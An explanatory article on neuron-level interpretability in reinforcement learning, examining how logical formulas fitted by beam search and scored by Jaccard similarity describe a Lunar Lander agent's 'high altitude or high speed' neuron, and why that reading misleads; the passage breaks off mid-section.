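# Neurons in reinforcement learning agents that respond to several unrelated conditions

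## What it means for one neuron to respond to several things

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and changes so as to score better. Most such programs now contain a neural network, a stack of simple arithmetic units, or neurons, whose connection strengths change during training. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers often look at its neurons one at a time and ask when each becomes active. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) examines a program that lands a small simulated spacecraft. One of the program's neurons is active when both landing legs touch the ground. The paper describes another as active when the craft is high up or moving quickly sideways, two conditions with no obvious connection. Either the neuron really combines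 unrelated things, or the description makes it look that way. To tell which, one needs to know what the neuron computes and how many different facts the word "or" can cover.

### From eight readings to an action

An agent is a program that chooses actions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The goal is a high total reward over a whole run, called an episode. A value function, V(s), estimates the total reward still to come from state s. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same estimate if the agent takes action a next. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value.

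The spacecraft task is a standard exercise from Gymnasium, an open library of practice environments. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page lists eight readings: horizontal and vertical position (the landing pad is at zero on both), horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and a yes-or-no reading for each leg's contact with the ground. The four actions are firing the left, main or right engine and doing nothing. Reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, firing an engine subtracts a fraction of a point per frame, a safe landing adds 100 points, and a crash subtracts 100. Every episode starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push. The readings use different scales, which matters when interpreting thresholds. For example, a vertical position of 1 stands for about 6.7 units of length, and a horizontal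 velocity of 1 stands for 5 units per second.

Jiang and colleagues put three layers of 64 units each between these readings and the choice of action. A unit in the first layer multiplies each reading by a weight of its own, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum on if it is positive. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero:

h(s) = max(0, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈ + b)

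A unit that cuts off negative sums this way is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's 64 outputs, and units in the third layer do the same with the second layer's outputs. The output layer computes four weighted sums of the third layer's outputs. Each sum is the Q-value of one action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A unit is active, or "fires", when its output exceeds an activation threshold β, which is normally zero for ReLU units.

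Two training methods are common in this field. DQN (deep Q-network) repeatedly moves the Q-value of an action the agent took towards the reward it received plus the slightly discounted highest Q-value the network gives for the next state. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions more probable when they turned out better than the value function predicted, and it limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Neither method specifies what a unit in the middle layers should respond to, so its responses are a by-product of training the network to produce the right outputs.

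### Polysemantic, multimodal, mixed

A unit is polysemantic when it responds to two or more conditions with no evident common meaning. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check for a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, they used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no blend of the three. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains that if the neuron were tracking "sleekness", for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but in experiments of this kind only cats and cars did.

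A unit can have several triggers without being polysemantic. In the same classifier, Olah and colleagues traced a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations along separate pathways, which the later neuron combines, a pattern they call "unioning over cases". A description of when the neuron fires would need an "or", but both conditions are views of a dog's head.

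Jiang and colleagues call their altitude-or-speed neuron multimodal. In this sense, a multimodal neuron has several separate sets of conditions, each enough to activate it, and the conditions may or may not be related. Elsewhere, "multimodal" usually refers to text, images and sound, as it does in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021), a study of the vision system CLIP. The main example is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which OpenAI described as responding to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero, drawn or in costume. These inputs look different but share a theme, so the neuron is close to the opposite of a polysemantic one.

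Neuroscience has an older term, mixed selectivity, for cells that respond to several things. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) apply it to a cell whose activity depends consistently on several statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if a weighted sum of the responses to each variable reproduces the cell's activity. Their example is a cell that responds to both written praise in an email and spoken praise. The mixing is nonlinear if no weighted sum reproduces the activity, as with a cell that fires only when a certain cue appears in a certain context. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) report in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* that researchers have found such cells across the brain.

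Papers disagree on whether mixed selectivity is the same thing as polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) treats them as one phenomenon with two names. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them, because mixed selectivity concerns combinations of task variables, whereas polysemanticity concerns unrelated properties. The distinction seems worth keeping for the lander, since altitude and speed are both ordinary task variables and a unit that adds up all eight readings will nearly always depend on both. Tye and colleagues call mixing "almost unavoidable" in artificial networks generally, because their units sum different signals and then apply a nonlinear step. Mixed selectivity is therefore expected in a lander neuron and is not evidence of polysemanticity. The borrowed term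 also fits imperfectly. An experimenter can set cue and context independently, but a lander's readings change together as it flies, so a unit that depends on one reading may appear to track another.

### Four readings of "fires for A or B"

The claim that a lander unit fires for A or B would be true, or nearly true, in at least four different situations.

| Reading | Lander example |
|---|---|
| A range | "Between 0.12 and 0.23 to the right of the pad, or beyond 0.23" just means "more than 0.12 to the right". |
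| A shared cause | "High up, or fast sideways", because in both cases a safe landing is still many steps away. |
| Nothing in common | "Right leg on the ground, or high up and turning left", with no link between the two in the task. |
| A weighted sum | "High up, or moving fast to the right", because altitude plus twice the rightward velocity exceeds a limit. |

Ranges are the easiest to spot. Jiang and colleagues cut horizontal position at −0.02, 0.12 and 0.23 and used the resulting intervals as the vocabulary for their formulas. Because of the cut at 0.23, a unit that responds to one thing, being well to the right, can come out as an "or" of two neighbouring intervals.

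Testing for a shared cause takes more work, since somebody has to guess the cause and then look for states that have it without having A or B. The guess in the table is that the unit tracks how far the craft is from a safe landing. A craft just above the pad but badly tilted also has a lot to do before it can land. If the unit doesn't respond there, that is evidence against the guess, just as we would doubt that a neuron detects sleekness if it didn't respond to ferrets.

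The conclusion that a neuron's conditions have nothing in common is always provisional, because it means only that the common features people have thought of don't fit. People are poor at guessing what may be useful to a network. For example, Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other, and later concluded that these neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Before that, a researcher might well have classed such a neuron as responding to a mixture of unrelated things.

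The weighted sum is the reading most easily mistaken for a real "or", and a small invented example shows how. Let y be the altitude reading and v the horizontal velocity, positive to the right, and let a unit compute

h = max(0, y + 2v − 1.2)

The unit fires whenever the sum is above zero, but a researcher who varied one reading at a time would find what look like two separate triggers. With no sideways motion, the unit fires above an altitude of 1.2, and at ground level it fires when v exceeds 0.6. The rule "y above 1.2 or v above 0.6" is right for many states but wrong for others. At y = 0.8 and v = 0.3, the sum is 0.2, so the unit fires although neither condition holds. At y = 1.3 and v = −0.2, the sum is −0.3, so the unit does not fire although the craft is above 1.2.

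As Black and colleagues explain, each ReLU unit in a network's first layer divides the input space with a single flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. On a chart of altitude against velocity, the invented unit's boundary is a straight diagonal line. The region where "y above 1.2 or v above 0.6" holds is L-shaped, and a flat boundary cannot follow its corner, so a first-layer unit can only approximate this "or". Deeper units can compute it exactly. For example, if one earlier unit outputs max(0, y − 1.2) and another outputs max(0, v − 0.6), a later unit that adds the two with positive weights and no bias fires exactly when at least one condition holds. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues describe sit in the last layer before the Q-values, where either arrangement is possible, and a formula with "or" in it fits both fairly well. States near the corner can distinguish the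 two arrangements if both readings are moderately high, or if one is high and the other is far in the opposite direction.

More than one reading may apply to the same unit. For example, if altitude plus twice the velocity were a good estimate of the time left before landing, the weighted sum would be the mechanism by which the unit tracks a shared cause, the time left.

### What goes wrong with a short label

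A label that names only one of a neuron's conditions can mislead people who rely on it. Someone who labels the lander neuron "high altitude" will expect it to be inactive near the ground, and will be wrong whenever the craft moves sideways at speed just above the surface. Switching the neuron off to change what the agent does at high altitude may also change what it does during those low, fast passes. The problem is worse for connections between such neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, none of which can be considered alone.

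Work on language models suggests that short labels often describe a neuron's activity poorly. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how GPT-4 wrote a brief explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron with one subtle meaning can be hard to explain briefly, but polysemantic neurons probably account for some of the failures. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's activity into several meanings before describing it, and their explanations tracked the activity significantly better than explanations written in a single pass.

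The most discussed explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has units. Under this hypothesis, features have overlapping directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of units, so a single unit takes part in several features. Shi and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

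Researchers usually separate such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active entries from a much larger set of directions. They hope that each entry will have one meaning even where the units have several, but the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active entries, so they still have to check whether each entry has a single meaning.

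## How a logical formula is fitted to a neuron and scored

A search program takes a list of yes-or-no statements about the state, joins some of them with "and", "or" and "not", and returns the combination that best matches a neuron's activity. A person then puts that formula into words, such as "high up, or moving quickly sideways". An "or" in the formula may come from the neuron, but it may also come from the list of statements or the way the program searches.

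### From recorded activity to a formula

Researchers first run the trained agent and collect a sample of the states it visits. Jiang and colleagues collected 10,000 states each for the lander and blackjack. They then fed each state s to the network and recorded the output h(s) of the neuron under study.

A formula is either true or false in a given state, so the program also treats the neuron as either active or inactive, counting it as active when its output h(s) exceeds the threshold β. Jiang and colleagues set β to zero. Some of the activations they print are negative, so they evidently read the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU. With β at zero, the neuron counts as active in the same states either way, because the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the sum is. They analyse only neurons that are active in more than 5% of the sampled states.

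Next comes the vocabulary. An atomic concept is a function C(s) that returns 1 if some simple statement holds in state s and 0 if it doesn't. "The left leg touches the ground" is one, and "altitude lies in this interval" is another. Logical operations on these zeros and ones are simple arithmetic:

- A ∧ B ("and") is the smaller of A(s) and B(s).
- A ∨ B ("or") is the larger of the two.
- ¬A ("not") is 1 − A(s).

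The length of a formula is the number of atomic concepts in it.

The program scores a formula by calculating J, its Jaccard similarity with the neuron. This is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number of states where at least one of the two holds. A perfect match gives 1, and a formula that is never true while the neuron is active gives 0. States where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false don't affect the score.

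The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length, so the program uses beam search. It scores short formulas, keeps the best ten (the beam width), builds longer formulas from those, and repeats the process up to a maximum length, which Jiang and colleagues set at five atomic concepts. Their pseudocode joins the surviving formulas only to one another, so a concept that appears in none of the ten survivors of the first round cannot return later. The original version of the method doesn't have this restriction, because it joins each survivor to fresh atomic concepts in every round.

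### Where the method comes from

That original version was made for image classifiers. An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the one label that matched it best. Mu and Andreas (2020) extended it from single labels to formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied the last convolutional layer, with 512 units, of a network trained to recognize scenes. Their vocabulary was 1,105 concepts (objects, parts of objects, colours and scenes) that people had marked pixel by pixel in a collection of images. They counted a unit as active at a pixel only if its output there was among the highest 0.5% of its outputs.

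Longer formulas matched the units better. The average J rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with a J of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17. It included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports ground.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully and that 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups. In 50 of them, the words in the formula were plainly related, for example different kinds of tower. Another 10 picked out a special case, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated, although the images had something in common. One of these formulas was "cradle or autobus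 or fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. Nobody had marked vertical rails in the images, so the program could only list things that have them.

Someone who read only the formulas would have counted those 28 units as polysemantic too, raising the share from 31% of the sample to 53%. The lower figure depends on two people having recognized the rails in the images, and it may still be too high, since they could have missed other shared features. The formulas also describe the units only loosely. An average J of about 0.1 means that, on average, the unit is active and its formula is true on only about a tenth of the pixels where either holds.

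### Intervals cut by the agent's own estimates

Turning a lander's readings into concepts doesn't require labeling by hand, but it does require thresholds, such as the height above which the lander counts as "high". In an early version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, dividing horizontal position into six regions and height into seven, and named an automatic method as future work. In the revised version, they used the agent's value function V(s), its estimate of the reward still to come, to set the thresholds.

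The idea is to cut a reading where the value estimate changes most, so that states within one interval have similar values. Variance reduction measures how well a set of cuts does this. In its usual form, for n sampled states split into K intervals with nₖ states in interval k, it is

Δ = Var(V) − Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Varₖ(V)

where Var(V) is the variance of the value estimate over all the states and Varₖ(V) is its variance inside interval k. Suppose that four states, in order of increasing altitude, have values of 10, 12, 50 and 52. Their overall variance is 401. A cut in the middle leaves a variance of 1 on each side, a reduction of 400. A cut after the first state leaves 10 alone and puts 12 with 50 and 52, which reduces the variance by only 147. The middle cut wins, since that is where the value jumps.

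If the cuts are well placed, adding intervals never reduces Δ, so maximizing Δ is not enough to choose the number of intervals, K. Jiang and colleagues looked for the elbow in the curve of Δ against K, the point after which more intervals increase Δ only slightly. They found it at K = 4, which requires three cuts.

Taking the cuts from the network's final estimate is less arbitrary than choosing round numbers, and it ties the vocabulary to what matters for the agent's reward. But a particular neuron may switch on at a different value. If it switches on halfway through an interval, every formula either includes the inactive half or leaves out the active half. The method also cuts each reading separately, so no atomic concept can express a weighted sum of two readings, and the program has to approximate it by combining the concepts it has.

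### An adding unit described with "or"

For example, suppose altitude y and speed v each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all 16 combinations are equally common. The unit fires when y + v is at least 3. The table gives y + v for every state, with the states where the unit fires in bold.

| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| **y = 1** | 1 | 2 | **3** | **4** |
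| **y = 2** | 2 | **3** | **4** | **5** |
| **y = 3** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

The unit is active in 10 of the 16 states. The formula "y = 3 or v = 3" is true in 7 states, the last row and the last column, and the unit fires in all of them. The formula misses the other three active states, so J is 7/10. The formula "y at least 2 or v at least 2" is true in 12 states, which include all 10 active ones and two inactive ones, (y, v) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its J is 10/12.

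| Formula | States where true | Active among them | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | 4 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| y ≥ 2 | 8 | 7 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| y = 3 or v = 3 | 7 | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| y ≥ 1 and v ≥ 1 | 9 | 8 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| y ≥ 2 or v ≥ 2 | 12 | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| (y ≥ 1 and v ≥ 1) or y = 3 or v = 3 | 11 | 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| always true | 16 | 10 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

The unit only adds two numbers and compares the sum with a limit, yet the two best formulas in the table both contain "or". The second-to-last formula reads like three separate rules: both readings are above zero, or the craft is at its highest, or it is at its fastest. A researcher who saw only that formula could easily mistake the unit for one that responds to several unrelated conditions.

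With at most five concepts, a formula built from statements like "y is at least 2" or "y equals 3" can score no higher than 10/11. Each row of the grid has a different set of active states, so an exact formula needs three statements about y to tell the four rows apart. It also needs three about v to tell the four columns apart, for a total of six concepts. Any shorter formula gets at least one state wrong. If the vocabulary contained the concept "y + v is at least 3", that concept alone would score 1 and the "or" would be unnecessary, much as it would have been for the vertical rails.

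### Checking a published score

In the example, a formula that is true in every state scores a J of 0.63. In general, if a neuron fires in a share p of the states, an always-true formula scores J = p, because both hold in a share p of the states and at least one holds in all of them. The firing rate is therefore the score someone can get without learning anything about the neuron. A formula that is unrelated to the neuron and true in only a share q of the states scores lower, with an expected J of about pq/(p + q − pq), which rises towards p as q approaches 1.

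The lander search can also build an always-true formula by joining the four intervals of one reading with "or". That formula's score equals the firing rate, so the best available formula can never score below it, and if a published one does, beam search has missed a better one. It is useful to measure how much of the distance between the firing rate and 1 a score covers. In the example, "y = 3 or v = 3" covers a fifth of that distance and "y at least 2 or v at least 2" covers 56%. A formula with a low score can still be a useful clue. For instance, "y = 3" scores only 0.40, well below the firing rate, but the unit fires in every state where the formula holds.

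Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and one of its neurons shows why the comparison matters. The neuron's formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Its J is 0.586, the highest of four neurons they present together, but they call its role unclear. Nearly every pair of sentences presumably meets those conditions, so the score is probably close to the neuron's firing rate. Another of the four recognizably tracks gender but scores only 0.123.

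For the same reason, scores from different studies are hard to compare. In the scene classifier, each unit is active at 0.5% of pixels by construction, so an always-true formula scores 0.005 and the average of 0.099 is about twenty times better. In the lander, β is zero and a neuron may well be active half the time, in which case a score of 0.5 is no better than that of an always-true formula. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that seldom fire but set no upper limit on firing rate, and they report no firing rates, so the reader has to estimate the baseline from other information.

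It also helps to split the formula into disjuncts, which are alternatives joined by "or" with no "or" inside them. Any formula can be rewritten this way. For example, "(A or B) and C" becomes "(A and C) or (B and C)". One can then count the active states that each disjunct covers and no other disjunct does. In "y at least 2 or v at least 2", each disjunct has three such states, and the two share four. In the formula that scores 10/11, "both at least 1" has three, "y = 3" has one, "v = 3" has one, and five are shared. Two of the formula's three apparent triggers therefore each add only one active state. A disjunct like that in a published formula may only be filling in the edge of a larger region.

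Coverage can be misleading, since the adding unit gives an even split of three and three for a formula that misdescribes how it works. The errors are more informative. The two best formulas wrongly include the states (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and in all of them y + v is 2, just below the unit's limit. When a formula's mistakes fall along a sloped line like this, the neuron probably depends on a sum.

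Finally, the formula should be scored on states that were not used to choose it. The search tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so that score is partly luck. Luck would matter little if the 10,000 states were independent, but successive states of a landing are nearly identical. If a landing takes a few hundred steps, the whole sample covers only a few dozen landings, and a disjunct that covers 50 active states may describe just one of them. The states used for scoring should therefore come from new episodes. Jiang and colleagues report no scores of this kind.

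Testing on new episodes can still miss errors in a formula, because the agent's own actions determine which states it visits. Suppose that in the miniature example the agent never visits (2, 0) or (0, 2). Then "y at least 2 or v at least 2" agrees with the unit in all 14 remaining states and scores a perfect 1 on both old and new episodes. The error would appear only if someone fed those two states to the network directly.

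### Tests of the measure itself

The choice of J as a measure can also be checked. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two tests to 18 measures. Each test starts with a correct description of a neuron and makes it less accurate. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the cases where the description is true, making it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random cases until the description is true twice as often, making it too broad. A good measure should give the altered description a lower score. To pass, a measure had to give a score more than 0.001 lower for over 90% of neurons, both in simulations and in real networks for images and text.

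Most of the measures failed at least one test. Recall, the share of a neuron's active cases that the description covers, doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds to pets, "animal" gets a perfect score. Precision, the share of the described cases in which the neuron is active, doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" also gets a perfect score. Accuracy fails for neurons that rarely fire, because the many inactive cases dominate the score. For a neuron active once in 1,000 cases, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005. Jaccard similarity and four other measures passed both tests. In the simulations, either kind of damage to the labels halved the Jaccard score, no matter how rarely the neuron fired.

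Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, but leave out three things that matter for reinforcement learning. One is neurons that fire in more than half of cases. The simulated neurons fired in at most 49.9% of cases, and the extra-labels test cannot go much higher, because it doubles the number of cases where a description is true, which is impossible if the description is already true more than half the time. Above that point, the penalty for being too broad shrinks. For a neuron that fires in 90% of states, a perfect description gets a J of 1 and one that is always true gets 0.9.

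The damage in the tests is also random, whereas a fitted formula's errors are systematic and fall in particular regions of the state space. J depends only on which states a formula picks out, so the six-concept formula that reproduces the adding unit exactly, with several "or"s in it, gets the same perfect score as "y + v is at least 3". No measure based only on those states can show which formula resembles the neuron's mechanism.

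The strength of a neuron's activity might show whether it adds its inputs or computes a true "or", but applying the threshold β discards that information. Suppose the miniature unit's output is max(0, y + v − 2). At altitude y = 3, the output rises from 1 to 4 as speed v goes from 0 to 3, so speed matters even when altitude alone is enough to make the unit fire. In a unit that computed a true "or", as max(0, y − 1) + max(0, v − 1), raising v from 0 to 1 would have no effect. Oikarinen and colleagues give a more general reason to keep the activation strengths. On neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, ordinary correlation, which uses the full activation values, separated right descriptions from wrong ones better than J did, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of those neurons were in final layers, so correlation may not outperform J on neurons in hidden layers.

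### How often the search misses the best formula

Even if J were the ideal measure, beam search may not find the formula with the highest J. Suppose the beam width in the miniature example is one, so that the program keeps only the best formula at each step. Two single concepts, "y at least 1" and "v at least 1", tie for the highest J, at 9/13. If the program keeps "y at least 1", the best formula it can make by adding one concept is "y at least 1 or v = 3", which scores 10/13, or 0.77. The formula "y at least 2 or v at least 2" scores 0.83, but the program never tests it because neither half was the best single concept. A width of three would have been enough here, but with larger vocabularies it is hard to know what width is enough.

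To find out how often this happens, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of a given form. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest score that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is already guaranteed to score higher. For example, extending a formula with "and" can only remove states. Since "y = 3" covers four of the ten active states, no formula made by adding "and" to it can score above 4/10. If another formula is guaranteed to score more than that, the program can discard all of these without scoring them.

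They compared the optimal formulas with those found by beam search on three image networks, using formulas of up to three concepts and a beam width of five. With a vocabulary of about 1,200 concepts that often overlap, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in score was small. Among the DenseNet units where the two searches disagreed, the average J was 0.039 with beam search and 0.041 at the optimum.

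Formulas with similar scores can describe a neuron differently. In one case beam search returned "(table or sink) and white", with a J of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white and table) or sink", with 0.040. Both describe a unit that responds to white tables and white sinks, but under the best formula it also responds to sinks of any other color. In another case the two searches tied, but beam search produced "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". No image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the images could not test that part of the formula. Splitting the formula into disjuncts and counting the images that each "not" removes would have revealed this.

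The activation range may affect the kind of mistake beam search makes. Most of these results use each unit's highest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on 50 DenseNet units with a broader range of high activations. Beam search missed the best formula for 33% of them, slightly fewer than before. But in 25% of those misses, up from none, it had found the right concepts and connected them wrongly, which lowered the score. They take this as a sign that broad ranges make it harder for beam search to find the most precise arrangement. That seems plausible, since a broad range includes more varied cases, so the placement of brackets matters more, and beam search fixes the innermost brackets first and cannot change them later. The evidence is slight, though, because a quarter of the misses is only about four units.

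Both conditions apply to the lander. With β at zero, the range covers every positive activation. The concepts also overlap everywhere, because each state lies in one interval of every numeric reading. But the lander's vocabulary is tiny. If each of the six numeric readings has four intervals, the two leg contacts bring the total to 26 concepts. By La Rosa and Gilpin's method of counting, these make about 650 million formulas of up to five concepts. An ordinary desktop computer could score all of them against 10,000 states in minutes, so beam search is unnecessary for a network of this kind.

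An exhaustive search would also show which other formulas score about as well as the best one. In the miniature example, "(y at least 1 and v at least 1) or y = 3 or v = 3" ties at 10/11 with "v = 3 or y at least 2 or (y at least 1 and v at least 2)". The second formula treats altitude and speed differently, although the unit treats them the same. If several formulas for a lander neuron score almost equally well and suggest different triggers, the exact conditions in the top-scoring formula are weak evidence about what the neuron responds to.

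## The lunar lander neuron read as "high altitude or high speed"

The lander neuron that seems to respond to altitude or speed is neuron 41, one of the 64 units in the network's last hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues describe it in two versions of their paper and give it a different formula in each. The first version dates from February 2025. The revised version, which appeared between then and the end of June 2026, contains the altitude-or-speed reading. Its formula is

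((ω₁ ∨ Vx₃) ∧ ¬RLeg) ∨ Vx₄ ∨ Y₄

Here ω is angular velocity, Vx is horizontal velocity, Y is altitude and RLeg is the right leg's contact with the ground. The subscripts number the intervals of each reading from lowest to highest. The formula contains five atomic concepts, the most the search allowed.

The formula has a Jaccard similarity J of 0.999 with the neuron, so the two can disagree in at most 15 of the 10,000 sampled states. In the states this agent visits, the formula therefore matches the neuron's firing almost exactly. Translating the formula as "high altitude or high speed" is more doubtful, because that reading depends on where the intervals begin and end.

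### The intervals behind the symbols

Jiang and colleagues took the three cuts for each numeric reading from a separate sample of 100,000 transitions. Their table labels the velocities in units per second and radians per second, but the agent receives rescaled readings. The last column below therefore converts the cuts using Gymnasium's scale factors.

| Reading | Cuts between intervals 1, 2, 3 and 4 | The same cuts in physical units |
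|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −0.02, 0.12, 0.23 | −0.2, 1.2, 2.3 units from the pad's centre |
| Altitude | 0.52, 0.91, 1.37 | 3.5, 6.1, 9.1 units |
| Horizontal velocity | −0.61, −0.34, 0.48 | −3.1, −1.7, 2.4 units per second |
| Vertical velocity | −0.66, −0.48, 0.07 | −5.0, −3.6, 0.5 units per second |
| Angle | −0.08, 0.07, 0.13 | −5, 4, 7 degrees |
| Angular velocity | 0.00, 0.004, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.23 radians per second |

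The craft's body is about 1.1 units wide and the landing pad is 4 units wide, according to Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the simulator's source code in an earlier release. Negative velocities point left or down, and a positive angular velocity turns the craft counterclockwise.

With these cuts, the five concepts in the formula are:

- ω₁: the craft is turning clockwise or not turning.
- Vx₃: its horizontal velocity lies between −0.34 and 0.48.
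- RLeg: its right leg is on the ground.
- Vx₄: it is moving right faster than 0.48.
- Y₄: its altitude is above 1.37.

Jiang and colleagues call the neuron multimodal because Y₄ and Vx₄ each activate it independently. They say the bracketed part of the formula covers a craft in the air with "specific rotational or moderate lateral movements". They conclude that neuron 41 monitors a "high-energy" state, in which the craft has high potential energy because it is high up or high kinetic energy because it is moving fast.

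This reading is partly correct. Either Y₄ or Vx₄ alone makes the formula true, and with so few mismatches the neuron must fire in nearly all the sampled states where one of them holds. But a condition can be enough to activate a neuron without being what the neuron represents, because other conditions may activate it too. The easiest way to find what else activates neuron 41 is to work out when the formula is false.

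### Every state in which the formula is false

The formula joins three parts with "or", so it is false only when all three are false. Vx₄ is false when horizontal velocity is at most 0.48, and Y₄ is false when altitude is at most 1.37. The bracketed part is false when the right leg is on the ground or when both ω₁ and Vx₃ are false. If Vx₃ is false and horizontal velocity is at most 0.48, the craft is moving left at 0.34 or more. If ω₁ is false, it is turning counterclockwise.

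Altitude doesn't matter once the right leg is touching the ground, because the terrain in *lunar_lander.py* never rises much above an altitude reading of 0.5. A craft on the ground therefore cannot be in Y₄, which leaves six cases.

| Right leg | Motion of the craft | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Altitude above 1.37 | True |
| Up | Altitude at most 1.37, horizontal velocity above −0.34 | True |
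| Up | Altitude at most 1.37, moving left at 0.34 or more, turning clockwise or not at all | True |
| Up | Altitude at most 1.37, moving left at 0.34 or more, turning counterclockwise | **False** |
| Down | Sliding right faster than 0.48 | True |
| Down | Any other motion | **False** |

When the right leg is up, the formula is true except when the craft is below the top altitude band, moving left quickly and turning counterclockwise. When the leg is down, the formula is false unless the craft is moving right quickly.

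The formula doesn't fit the high-energy reading. The interval Vx₃ includes zero, so "moderate lateral movement" covers a craft with no sideways movement. A craft hovering just above the pad satisfies the formula, even though it has about as little energy as a flying craft can have. Every gentle landing passes through such states, and the sample must contain far more than 15 of them, so the neuron itself fires there too.

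The formula can also be false at high energy. Consider a craft at an altitude of 0.9, moving left at 0.8 and turning counterclockwise, with no vertical motion. Its height is 6 units and its speed is 4 units per second. With the simulator's default gravity of 10, its energy per unit of mass, measured from the level of the pad and ignoring rotation, is

10 × 6 + ½ × 4² = 68

For a craft hovering at an altitude of 0.1, the figure is 6.7. The formula is true for the craft with less energy and false for the one with ten times as much. Unlike kinetic energy, it also treats left and right differently and ignores vertical velocity, so a fast fall does not count as high speed.

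The hovering craft also counts against the idea that the neuron tracks how many steps remain before a safe landing, because the neuron is still firing when the craft is about to touch down.

### How much altitude and speed contribute

The paper gives two different lower bounds for Y₄. The passages on neurons 41 and 9 both put it at 0.91, but the table puts it at 1.37 and uses 0.91 as the lower edge of Y₃. "High altitude" could therefore mean above 0.91 or above 1.37. The high-energy reading still fails with either bound, because both of the examples above are below 0.91 or too low to matter.

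If the table is right, Y₄ covers little more than the start of each episode. In *lunar_lander.py*, the craft starts at an altitude reading of 1.41, 0.04 above the cut. The random push at the start can change its velocity by about 4 units per second in each direction. With the engines off, the craft leaves Y₄ after about 3 frames if pushed hard downwards, about 12 with no vertical push, and about 43 if pushed hard upwards. At 50 frames per second, even the longest case lasts less than a second.

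All craft in Y₄ have their legs up, so most already satisfy the bracketed part of the formula. Y₄ makes a difference only for those moving left quickly and turning counterclockwise. The push produces horizontal velocities of up to about 0.8 in either direction, all equally likely, so roughly three launches in ten exceed 0.34 to the left, and Y₄ can make a difference at launch only in those.

"High speed" contributes even less. While the right leg is up, Vx₃ and Vx₄ cover adjacent ranges and together mean "horizontal velocity above −0.34". The boundary between them at 0.48 has no special meaning in the formula for a craft in the air. It comes from the value estimate, and the search needed a second concept to cover the rest of the range. Vx₄ acts as a separate trigger only when the right leg is down and the craft is sliding right at more than 2.4 units per second, which should seldom happen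 with an agent that lands well.

If the vocabulary had contained the single concept "horizontal velocity above −0.34", a formula with four concepts would have done almost as well:

((ω₁ ∨ "velocity above −0.34") ∧ ¬RLeg) ∨ Y₄

The high-speed trigger has disappeared from this version, though the neuron hasn't changed.

### An earlier formula for the same neuron

In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues had described neuron 41 quite differently. Its formula then was

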